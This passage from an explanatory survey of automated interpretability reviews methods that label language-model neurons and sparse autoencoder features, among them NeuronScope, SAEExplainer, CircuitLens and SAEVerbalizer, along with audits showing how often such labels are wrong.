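1. GPT-4o reads a neuron's highly activating texts and writes several broad explanations, keeping every plausible pattern.
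2. GPT-4o splits these into sentences that each state one condition, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'."
3. A program groups sentences with similar meanings and keeps the most central one from each group.
4. GPT-4o revises each of these sentences for up to five rounds. In every round it writes eight candidates, a simulator predicts activations from each, and the program keeps the one whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

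For one neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the first step produced three long explanations about calculations, the beginnings of lines of code, and faulty or incomplete code. GPT-4o split them into 16 sentences, and grouping reduced these to six. The final explanations include ones about plus signs that mark added lines in code, the "#" that begins a Python comment, and unfinished code.

Liu and colleagues tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The table gives the range of the four layer averages:

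| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Revision improved the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. This is good evidence for the fourth step, but it doesn't show that several explanations are better than one, because the explanations were already split before revision. To compare with an existing method that writes one description per neuron, Liu and colleagues give example descriptions instead of average scores.

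These examples also suggest that NeuronScope can count too many meanings. One neuron's single description is that it responds to the names of particular US cities, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope produces three explanations for it: the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), cities known for particular institutions or events, and towns and cities anywhere in the world. The third includes the other two, so the explanations look more like guesses at how broad one meaning is than separate meanings.

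This can happen because the program groups sentences from the explanations rather than the texts that activate the neuron, and two differently worded sentences may fit exactly the same texts. Checking which activating texts fit each explanation would test this directly. If "Rolla" and "towns and cities" are separate meanings, each should fit some texts that the other doesn't. They can't be separate in that sense, because every text about Rolla also fits "towns and cities".

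NeuronScope also starts with only highly activating texts. If these are all about contract law but the neuron also responds to recipes, splitting the explanation can produce several descriptions of contracts and none of recipes. Separating meanings works best when the sample covers more of the activation range.

### A pattern that depends on the corpus

A pattern shared by a neuron's strongest examples in one dataset may not hold in another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that the strongest examples for a neuron in BERT, an older language model from Google, could appear to share one simple concept in one dataset and an unrelated concept in another. The neuron was in fact encoding something far more complex than either concept.

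The paper traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to the fact that common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences.

The two causes could work together. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's vectors for film reviews lie in one region and its vectors for encyclopedia articles in another, with similar texts close together in each. The reviews furthest in any direction will then probably be near one another, and so have a similar subject. They might all praise the acting. The encyclopedia articles furthest in the same direction might all be about rivers. Someone who searched only the reviews would find ten consistent examples and draw a convincing but misleading explanation from them.

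The illusion also occurred for linear combinations of neurons. Sparse autoencoder features are combinations of this kind, so consistent top examples don't prove that a feature has a single meaning either. But the BERT study predates current feature methods, and a feature that is usually zero might be less prone to the illusion than an arbitrary direction.

A difference between corpora is not always an illusion, because one broader explanation may cover both sets of examples. The Pythia feature with one explanation about bacteria and another about computer viruses could respond to infection in general, which new examples could test. It is hard to think of a useful broader explanation that covers both praise and rivers.

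Researchers can check for this problem by searching several corpora and listing the top ten examples from each separately. Combining the corpora before ranking is less reliable, because all ten examples may come from the corpus with the strongest activations.

### Writing texts instead of searching for them

Even with more corpora, the examples are limited to texts that someone has already written. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got around this limit by writing prompts to activate "dead" features. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, train a language model to write activating texts for any direction.

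Their text generator starts as a copy of the subject model, Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers insert a direction $v$ into the copy's residual stream, and the copy writes a short text $x$. The original model then reads this text, and the generator's reward is

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x))$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the original model's residual stream at token $t$ in one chosen layer. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Before this stage, the researchers train the generator on pairs of directions and matching texts so that it can begin with sensible guesses.

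For a sparse autoencoder feature, $v$ is the feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. With bias $b$, the feature's activation before the autoencoder applies its threshold is

$$a_t = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(v, h_t)\,|v|\,|h_t| + b\big)$$

A higher cosine raises the activation if the length of $h_t$ stays the same. The reward doesn't depend on that length, so the generator isn't trained to maximize the activation, and texts with higher activations may exist.

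De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 512 features from an autoencoder that they had not used in training. They compared the strongest of eight generated texts with the strongest activation in a corpus of 10 million tokens:

| Result for the strongest of eight generated texts | Share of features |
|---|---|
| activates the feature | 89% |
| reaches at least half of the corpus maximum | 78% |
| exceeds the corpus maximum | 31% |

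For nearly a third of the features, the "top-activating example" was the strongest only within that corpus. Neuronpedia's corpora of 3.1 million tokens are smaller, so stronger texts should be easier to find outside them. A stronger text may support an explanation rather than contradict it, for example if the explanation is "hurricanes" and the text is also about hurricanes.

The generator also failed on 6.5% of the features, for which none of 64 generated texts produced an activation. It failed especially often on rare features and on those that depend on position or layout. Its failure rate was 29% for features related to lists and tables, but only 0.1% for features related to topics.

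Generated texts worked very well for steering vectors, another kind of direction, which researchers add to the residual stream to push a model's output towards a concept. A judge read eight texts for each of 334 steering vectors and chose the concept from ten candidates. It was right 95.8% of the time with generated texts and 61.4% of the time with the closest matches from the corpus. Corpus texts can match a direction weakly or by accident, and a reader may then notice the wrong thing about them.

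For autoencoder features, however, the corpus examples led to better explanations. An explainer received either 16 corpus excerpts or the 16 strongest of 64 generated texts. A judge using the explanations from corpus excerpts recognised 71% of new excerpts that activate the feature. With explanations from generated texts, it recognised 38%, but it was better at rejecting excerpts that don't activate the feature.

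De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that the generated texts are too similar to one another. The generated sets of eight scored 2.2 on a measure of how many distinct texts a set effectively contains, while the corpus sets scored 2.9. The reward depends only on how well each text matches the direction, so finding a second kind of text that also matches doesn't increase it. But choosing a more varied set from the generated texts did not close the gap.

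Generated texts may be more useful for testing an explanation than for writing one. If a feature is labeled "hurricanes" but a generated text about a rail strike activates it more strongly than any hurricane excerpt, the label is too narrow. Running the subject model on the new text is enough to confirm the activation.

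## How often are the explanations wrong, and why?

In September 2023, four months after OpenAI released its explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons, Jing Huang and four colleagues published an audit of them, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They looked only at explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which should have been the most reliable. They counted about 1,700 neurons with such an explanation, or 0.6% of the total, while OpenAI had reported about 1,000. They picked 300 of the 1,700 at random and tested whether each neuron fires on everything its explanation names and on nothing else.

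### The 2023 audit

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit an explanation and write a sentence around each one. A word or phrase counted as a success if the neuron's activation on it was above zero. To measure recall, they searched a corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the explanation.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. In other words, the neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the words their explanations named, and about half of the words that activated them didn't fit. The F1 score combines the two measures:

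$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The explanations scored 0.56 on average. When they were paired with random neurons they scored 0.00, so they did contain information about the neurons they were written for. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

Within this group, a higher simulation score did not mean a better explanation; its correlation with F1 was −0.1. But every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1. A correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range, and the result can't be extended to explanations with low scores.

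GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron fired about as strongly when the researchers replaced the adjectives in their test sentences with opposites, such as "enormous" for "tiny". Of the 100 explanations with recall errors that they read, at least six involved opposites. Another neuron, labelled "days of the week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days that did not activate it had no "on" before them. In most cases, though, the unexpected words formed a coherent group unrelated to the explanation, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

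### Changing the neurons

The audit's other test was whether the model uses the neurons to represent the concept in their explanation. Suppose GPT-2 XL correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Researchers can run it again on the same prompt, but set some of its neurons to the activations they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001.

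Huang and colleagues ran such tests for six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. These concepts cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. They chose which neurons to change in three ways: by how confidently GPT-4's explanations matched the concept, at random, or by measuring which neurons were active on the relevant words and inactive on others.

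Neurons chosen by measurement had by far the largest effect. Neurons chosen from their explanations had about as much effect as random ones, except for numbers, where they had somewhat more, so the explanations would usually not have helped someone choose which neurons to edit.

This comparison puts the explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers picked the measured neurons using the test inputs, which favored those neurons, and OpenAI had claimed only to describe what activates a neuron. The researchers also found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer, so part of the failure comes from studying single neurons and would remain however good the descriptions were.

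### Is "all and only" too strict?

English explanations can be too vague to settle which examples they cover. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella or lasagne, and "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. Huang and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that a programming language or another formal notation might be a better medium. Boggust and colleagues' pattern language is one attempt at such a notation.

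Vagueness probably accounts for some of the errors, but not most. The researchers checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the ambiguous ones. "Small or minor changes" also can't reasonably be read to include "enormous", or "days of the week" to include Facebook.

The threshold is a better reason for leniency, because any activation above zero counts as firing, however weak. Counting weak activations makes the precision test easier to pass, but it can lower recall when they occur on unrelated words. A reader who cares only about strong activations therefore has more reason to worry about the precision of 0.64 than about the recall of 0.50.

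### Labels for sparse features

The audit concerns one explainer from 2023 and the neurons of a small model. For features, Meng and colleagues made a simpler check in 2026. They read the top examples of 200 random features from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B and compared them with the labels on Neuronpedia:

| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The top examples had no coherent pattern | 155 | 77.5% |
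| Coherent pattern, accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate label | 22 | 11% |

Even when a pattern was visible, the label was wrong about half the time. The sample comes from one autoencoder with 262,000 features, and a single team made the judgments, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The 155 features without a pattern may have no short description, so the explainer did not necessarily fail on those. It did fail on the 22 features with a visible pattern but a wrong label, because a person reading the same examples could see what they had in common.

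### Too broad

A common error is to name a category when the feature responds to only one member of it. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B that Neuronpedia labels "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML, written to fit that label, did not activate the feature, but a sentence about Dart, Google's programming language, activated it at 135.5, well above the highest value Neuronpedia had stored.

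A broad label can be true of a feature and still not identify it. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls it a collision when one explanation fits many different features, the reverse of polysemanticity. Tests that score one feature at a time miss collisions, because the label "web development" may predict each of a dozen features fairly well.

Some explanations are wrong because the autoencoder has divided a concept oddly. *DECODE* (2026) discusses two ways this can happen. Two features may each respond to half of the vocabulary of mathematics, with no discernible difference between the halves. Or a feature may respond to a concept except in a few arbitrary cases, which activate another feature instead. In either case, "mathematical terms" would be a natural label, because an explainer that sees only one feature's top examples cannot detect the gaps.

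### Invented themes

An explainer can also find a plausible pattern that isn't what activates the feature. On Neuronpedia, GPT-5 labeled a feature in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B as third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s". When He and colleagues tried a sentence with three such verbs, "checks", "signs" and "sends", the activation was zero. Their own explainer described the feature as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing three such titles gave an activation of 12.4, compared with the highest value stored on Neuronpedia, 3.0.

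GPT-5's label fits the evidence it had, since "Hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s", but it should have described the specific word instead of generalising from the grammar. The new description may also be inexact, because a sentence with "Hates" in three titles can't show whether the feature responds to the word only in film titles or anywhere it is capitalised.

Explaining a feature by a theme is especially tempting when its strongest examples all come from one kind of text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took features that seemed to be about reasoning and inserted the tokens that most activated them into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, although the increase was weak for some of them. Such features respond at least partly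 to particular words, so "reasoning" would be a poor description of them even though it would accurately describe the texts in their strongest examples.

### Writing many descriptions and keeping the best

Explainers often do produce the right answer if they get enough attempts. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, asked GPT-4o-mini for several descriptions of each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. (This Huang is Vincent Huang of Transluce, who was not involved in the 2023 audit.) For one neuron in layer 31, they print five:

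| Description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| specific capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| specific delimited terms | 0.04 |
| terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

"Stability" is an invented theme, probably suggested by words that contain "stab". With only one attempt, the explainer could easily have stopped there.

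In their method, the explainer writes up to 50 descriptions, using prompts that contain different worked examples and between 10 and 20 top examples. A simulator then uses each description to predict activations on new text, and the researchers keep the description whose predictions correlate best with the real activations. They fine-tune the explainer on the selected descriptions so that it needs fewer attempts. They also fine-tune the simulator, an 8-billion-parameter model, to output an activation for every token directly, which removes the long prompt that made OpenAI's simulation require so much compute.

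For the published descriptions, the tuned explainer made 25 attempts at describing each neuron's positive activations and another 25 at its negative ones. Labelling all 458,752 neurons cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents each. The benefit of further attempts falls off quickly, though the tuned GPT-4o-mini does as well with 50 attempts as the original would with 150.

On 100 random neurons, the explainer's chosen descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those written by a human expert, who was one of the paper's authors. The tuned simulator used for scoring had learned from similar machine-written descriptions, so it could have favoured the explainer's. With an untuned 70-billion-parameter simulator, the explainer's descriptions still scored slightly higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34. However, the explainer wrote 25 descriptions per neuron, while the expert wrote only three.

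Selecting explanations by score works only as well as the score itself. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on 20 of the strongest new excerpts and 5 random ones, a mixture that rarely penalises broad descriptions. Users later found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content, and the researchers concluded that they needed to measure precision. They also warn that a tuned simulator may learn to see patterns in a description that a person wouldn't. Transluce has since released a simulator for scoring explanations of features.

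### Rewarding descriptions that activate the feature

SAEExplainer, published in June 2026, tests a description by checking whether texts written to fit it activate the feature.

The explainer is a copy of the subject model's instruction-tuned version, and it never sees any example texts. Instead, its prompt has a placeholder token where the feature's description should go. After the second layer, He and colleagues add the feature's output direction $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at that token, scaled to the same length as $h$:

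$$h' = h + \frac{\|h\|}{\|v\|}\, v$$

The explainer first learns to produce Neuronpedia's labels from these directions. It then writes six candidate descriptions for each new feature. Another model writes four short texts for each candidate, the subject model processes them, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation across the four. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is normally the next best that scored at least 15% lower, so that the explainer learns to tell a good description from a nearly convincing one. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, then makes answers like the preferred one more likely and those like the rejected one less likely. The researchers run the whole process twice.

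For example, after training on Neuronpedia's labels, the explainer described a feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B as "HTML tags and their attributes". After one round of preference training, it described the feature as the tag for a table footnote, and after two rounds, as the tags for superscript text. Only texts based on the last description strongly activated the feature.

The main test, generative accuracy, has a model write ten sentences from a description. It counts how many reach at least half of the highest activation stored on Neuronpedia. These are averages in per cent, over 300 features per layer that were not used in training:

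| Model and layer | Neuronpedia's default label (GPT-4o-mini) | GPT-5 label | Claude Sonnet 4.5 label | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
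| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

On the two smaller models, a stronger explainer accounts for most of SAEExplainer's improvement over the default labels. Claude's labels, available on Neuronpedia, achieve at least three quarters of that improvement on those models, but less than half of it on the 27-billion-parameter model.

SAEExplainer's lead in generative accuracy is unsurprising, because its training rewards something very similar. A test with people is more independent of that training. Three annotators read descriptions of features and picked which of two similar texts activated each feature. They averaged 43.7 correct answers out of 50 with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with Neuronpedia's default ones, where guessing would give 25.

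Collisions, where dissimilar features get similar descriptions, also became rarer. The researchers took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and measured what share of them had descriptions among the most similar 10%. That share was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. It would be 10% if descriptions were unrelated to directions.

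The reward doesn't penalize a description for what it leaves out. If a feature responds to both contracts and recipes, "recipes" can earn the full reward if recipes activate the feature strongly. When He et al. raised the number of candidates from 2 to 10, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions became worse at predicting the feature's effect on output. They conclude that rewarding maximum activation sacrifices broader meaning. The method also needs an explainer whose internal vectors have the same length as the subject model's, and generating the training pairs for a 9-billion-parameter model takes three to four hours per round on one GPU.

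### The token that fires and the token that caused it

Activations show where a feature fires, and explainers tend to assume that the reason is in the same place. But the attention blocks copy information from earlier tokens, so the cause may lie several words back. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes three features with similar labels and quite different triggers:

| Label | When the feature fires |
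|---|---|
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | mainly on tokens that follow "cup of" or "drank" |
| "topics related to coffee", with further detail | most strongly on other words near a mention of coffee, such as "Africa", which doesn't activate it near "zebras" |
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | on "coffee" and similar words in any context |

Only the third feature activates on the token that triggers it. OpenAI's format puts the highest number beside "Africa", and Neuronpedia's lists would give "Africa" as the peak token. With either format, the explainer has to find "coffee" among the surrounding words without help.

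A feature is harder to explain when its peak tokens are function words. *Circuit Insights* describes a transcoder feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B that, in texts about anatomy, often fires on "and", "our", "in" and "the". It helps the model name a body part next, such as "knee" after "flexion in". An explainer couldn't tell this from the peak tokens alone, but might from Neuronpedia's list of the tokens that follow them. The feature also has clusters of examples involving dashes and abbreviations.

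### Tracing the cause

CircuitLens, one of two methods in *Circuit Insights*, calculates which earlier tokens contributed to an activation. When an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention block) copies information from token $s$ to token $t$, its direct contribution to a feature is

$$A_{t,s}\,\big(f \cdot W r_s\big)$$

Here $A_{t,s}$ is the weight the head gives token $s$, $r_s$ is the residual stream at $s$, $W$ is the matrix the head applies to what it copies, and $f$ is the feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. If the head gives "coffee" a weight of 0.5 and the product in brackets is 6, "coffee" adds 3 to the feature's input at "Africa".

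The program keeps only the tokens with unusually large contributions and blanks out the rest, so the explainer would see little more than "coffee [...] Africa". It can also mark which words in the model's continuation the feature helped produce. It then groups the examples by which heads and earlier features contributed. The explainer describes each group separately and then combines the descriptions.

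One feature in layer 12 fires on many different nouns with no obvious theme. Blanking out the words that don't affect its activation leaves words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter" beside the nouns, which suggests that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned.

The paper scores its descriptions with the FADE measures on ten layers of Gemma 2 2B. Averaging its results over the layers gives:

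| Method | Text searched | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's labels | Neuronpedia's examples | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Puri and colleagues' highlighted excerpts | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| CircuitLens, with output words | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| CircuitLens, with output words | 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

When CircuitLens used the same text as the method based on highlighted excerpts, it scored much higher on clarity and about the same on purity. Its descriptions make it easier for a writer to activate a feature, but they cover little more of what the feature does. On the small corpus, its purity was well below that of the older methods. Corpus size may not be the only reason, because the small sample also included weaker activations.

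In layer 12, which the paper calls extremely dependent on context, clarity rose only from 0.17 to 0.27. The formula takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that a head copied information from "coffee" but not why the head attended to that word. The full analysis takes about 20 GPU-hours per thousand features. At Puri and colleagues' price of $1 per GPU-hour, that costs roughly a hundred times as much as writing ordinary explanations with GPT-4o-mini.

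### Reading the weights

WeightLens, the other method in *Circuit Insights*, uses neither example texts nor an explainer. It first compares a feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ with the model's initial vector for every vocabulary token and keeps the extreme matches. Then it finds earlier features whose output directions align with that row and adds the tokens already found for them. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token in isolation and discards those that don't activate the feature.

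A layer 20 feature that fires on "all" shows why these steps are necessary. The tokens that match it directly, "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", are meaningless here, and none of them activates it. But it is very strongly connected to a layer 18 feature that matches "All", "all" and "ALL".

WeightLens produces a list of words, so its explanations can't include an invented theme. Its clarity averaged 0.63 over the same ten layers, compared with 0.46 for Neuronpedia's labels on the same features. Its purity was lower, at 0.54 compared with 0.65, because a list of single words leaves out whatever the feature does in context. For a feature that fires on Python code for drawing plots, WeightLens confirmed the word "receptor" but not "plots", because "plots" alone doesn't activate the feature.

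Many features aren't tied to particular tokens. WeightLens found a description for 58.8% of the transcoder features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Descriptions from ordinary explainers also score poorly on the remaining features. Every method seems to find token-specific features easy to explain and the others hard.

### Describing a direction without examples

SAEVerbalizer, which Meng and colleagues published in August 2026, resembles the first stage of SAEExplainer. It adds a feature's output direction to a language model's residual stream, and the model completes the sentence "The target concept is:". The researchers train only the layers after the one where the direction is added, using up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels. They use a judge model to filter out vague labels and features whose examples have no clear pattern.

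Their hope is that a model reading the direction itself won't be distracted by what the example texts happen to share. In some cases it does give a narrower answer:

| What the strongest examples have in common | Neuronpedia's label | SAEVerbalizer's |
|---|---|---|
| the word "forever" | "lasting, enduring, eternal states" | "forever" |
| the word "nasty" | "describing bad or unpleasant things" | "nasty" |
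| mostly the phrase "guess what" | "guessing or asking questions" | "guess what" |

The researchers selected these cases, so they don't show how often this happens. The researchers also systematically measured how often the model's output agreed with a filtered Neuronpedia label for a feature outside the training set. With Gemma 3 27B and a layer-16 autoencoder, the rate was 52.3% on ordinary filtered features and 56.1% on a stricter selection. It reached 80.5% on strictly selected features with low index numbers, which are trained to carry the most general information in this type of autoencoder. Without training, the model agreed at most 2.5% of the time. Agreement was lower in later layers. With 12,000 training labels, it fell from 48.1% in layer 16 to 24.5% in layer 53 on the ordinary filtered features.

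Agreement with the labels is a weak standard. The judge accepts an answer that is broader or narrower than the label, so "web development" would count as a match for "Dart". The labels are also themselves explanations written from top examples, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. When they checked features by hand, they found no coherent pattern in 77.5% of them. The tests filter out such features, but SAEVerbalizer would still give each one a short, confident label.

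Like SAEExplainer, this method uses only a feature's output direction, whereas the feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it fires. For the feature that fires on business competition and promotes talk of war, the output direction may suggest "war" rather than business competition. The method's clearest advantage is that, once trained, it needs no corpus or top examples. It also worked on a second autoencoder for the same layer without further training.

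### Which Neuronpedia labels?

Three of these papers compare their results with Neuronpedia's labels. The default labels come from GPT-4o-mini and follow Bills and colleagues' method, according to He and colleagues, who don't name the method behind the GPT-5 and Claude labels. *Circuit Insights* assumes that its baseline labels come from Bills and colleagues' method, and the labels' wording supports this. One label, for a feature in layer 21, begins "words related to the life cycle of insects", the kind of padding that Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* is meant to avoid. Meng and colleagues say only that the labels come from top-activating examples.

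None of the three therefore establishes that its method beats *np_max-act-logits*. The default labels used for comparison come mostly from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the SAEExplainer table shows how much of the gap a newer explainer can close.
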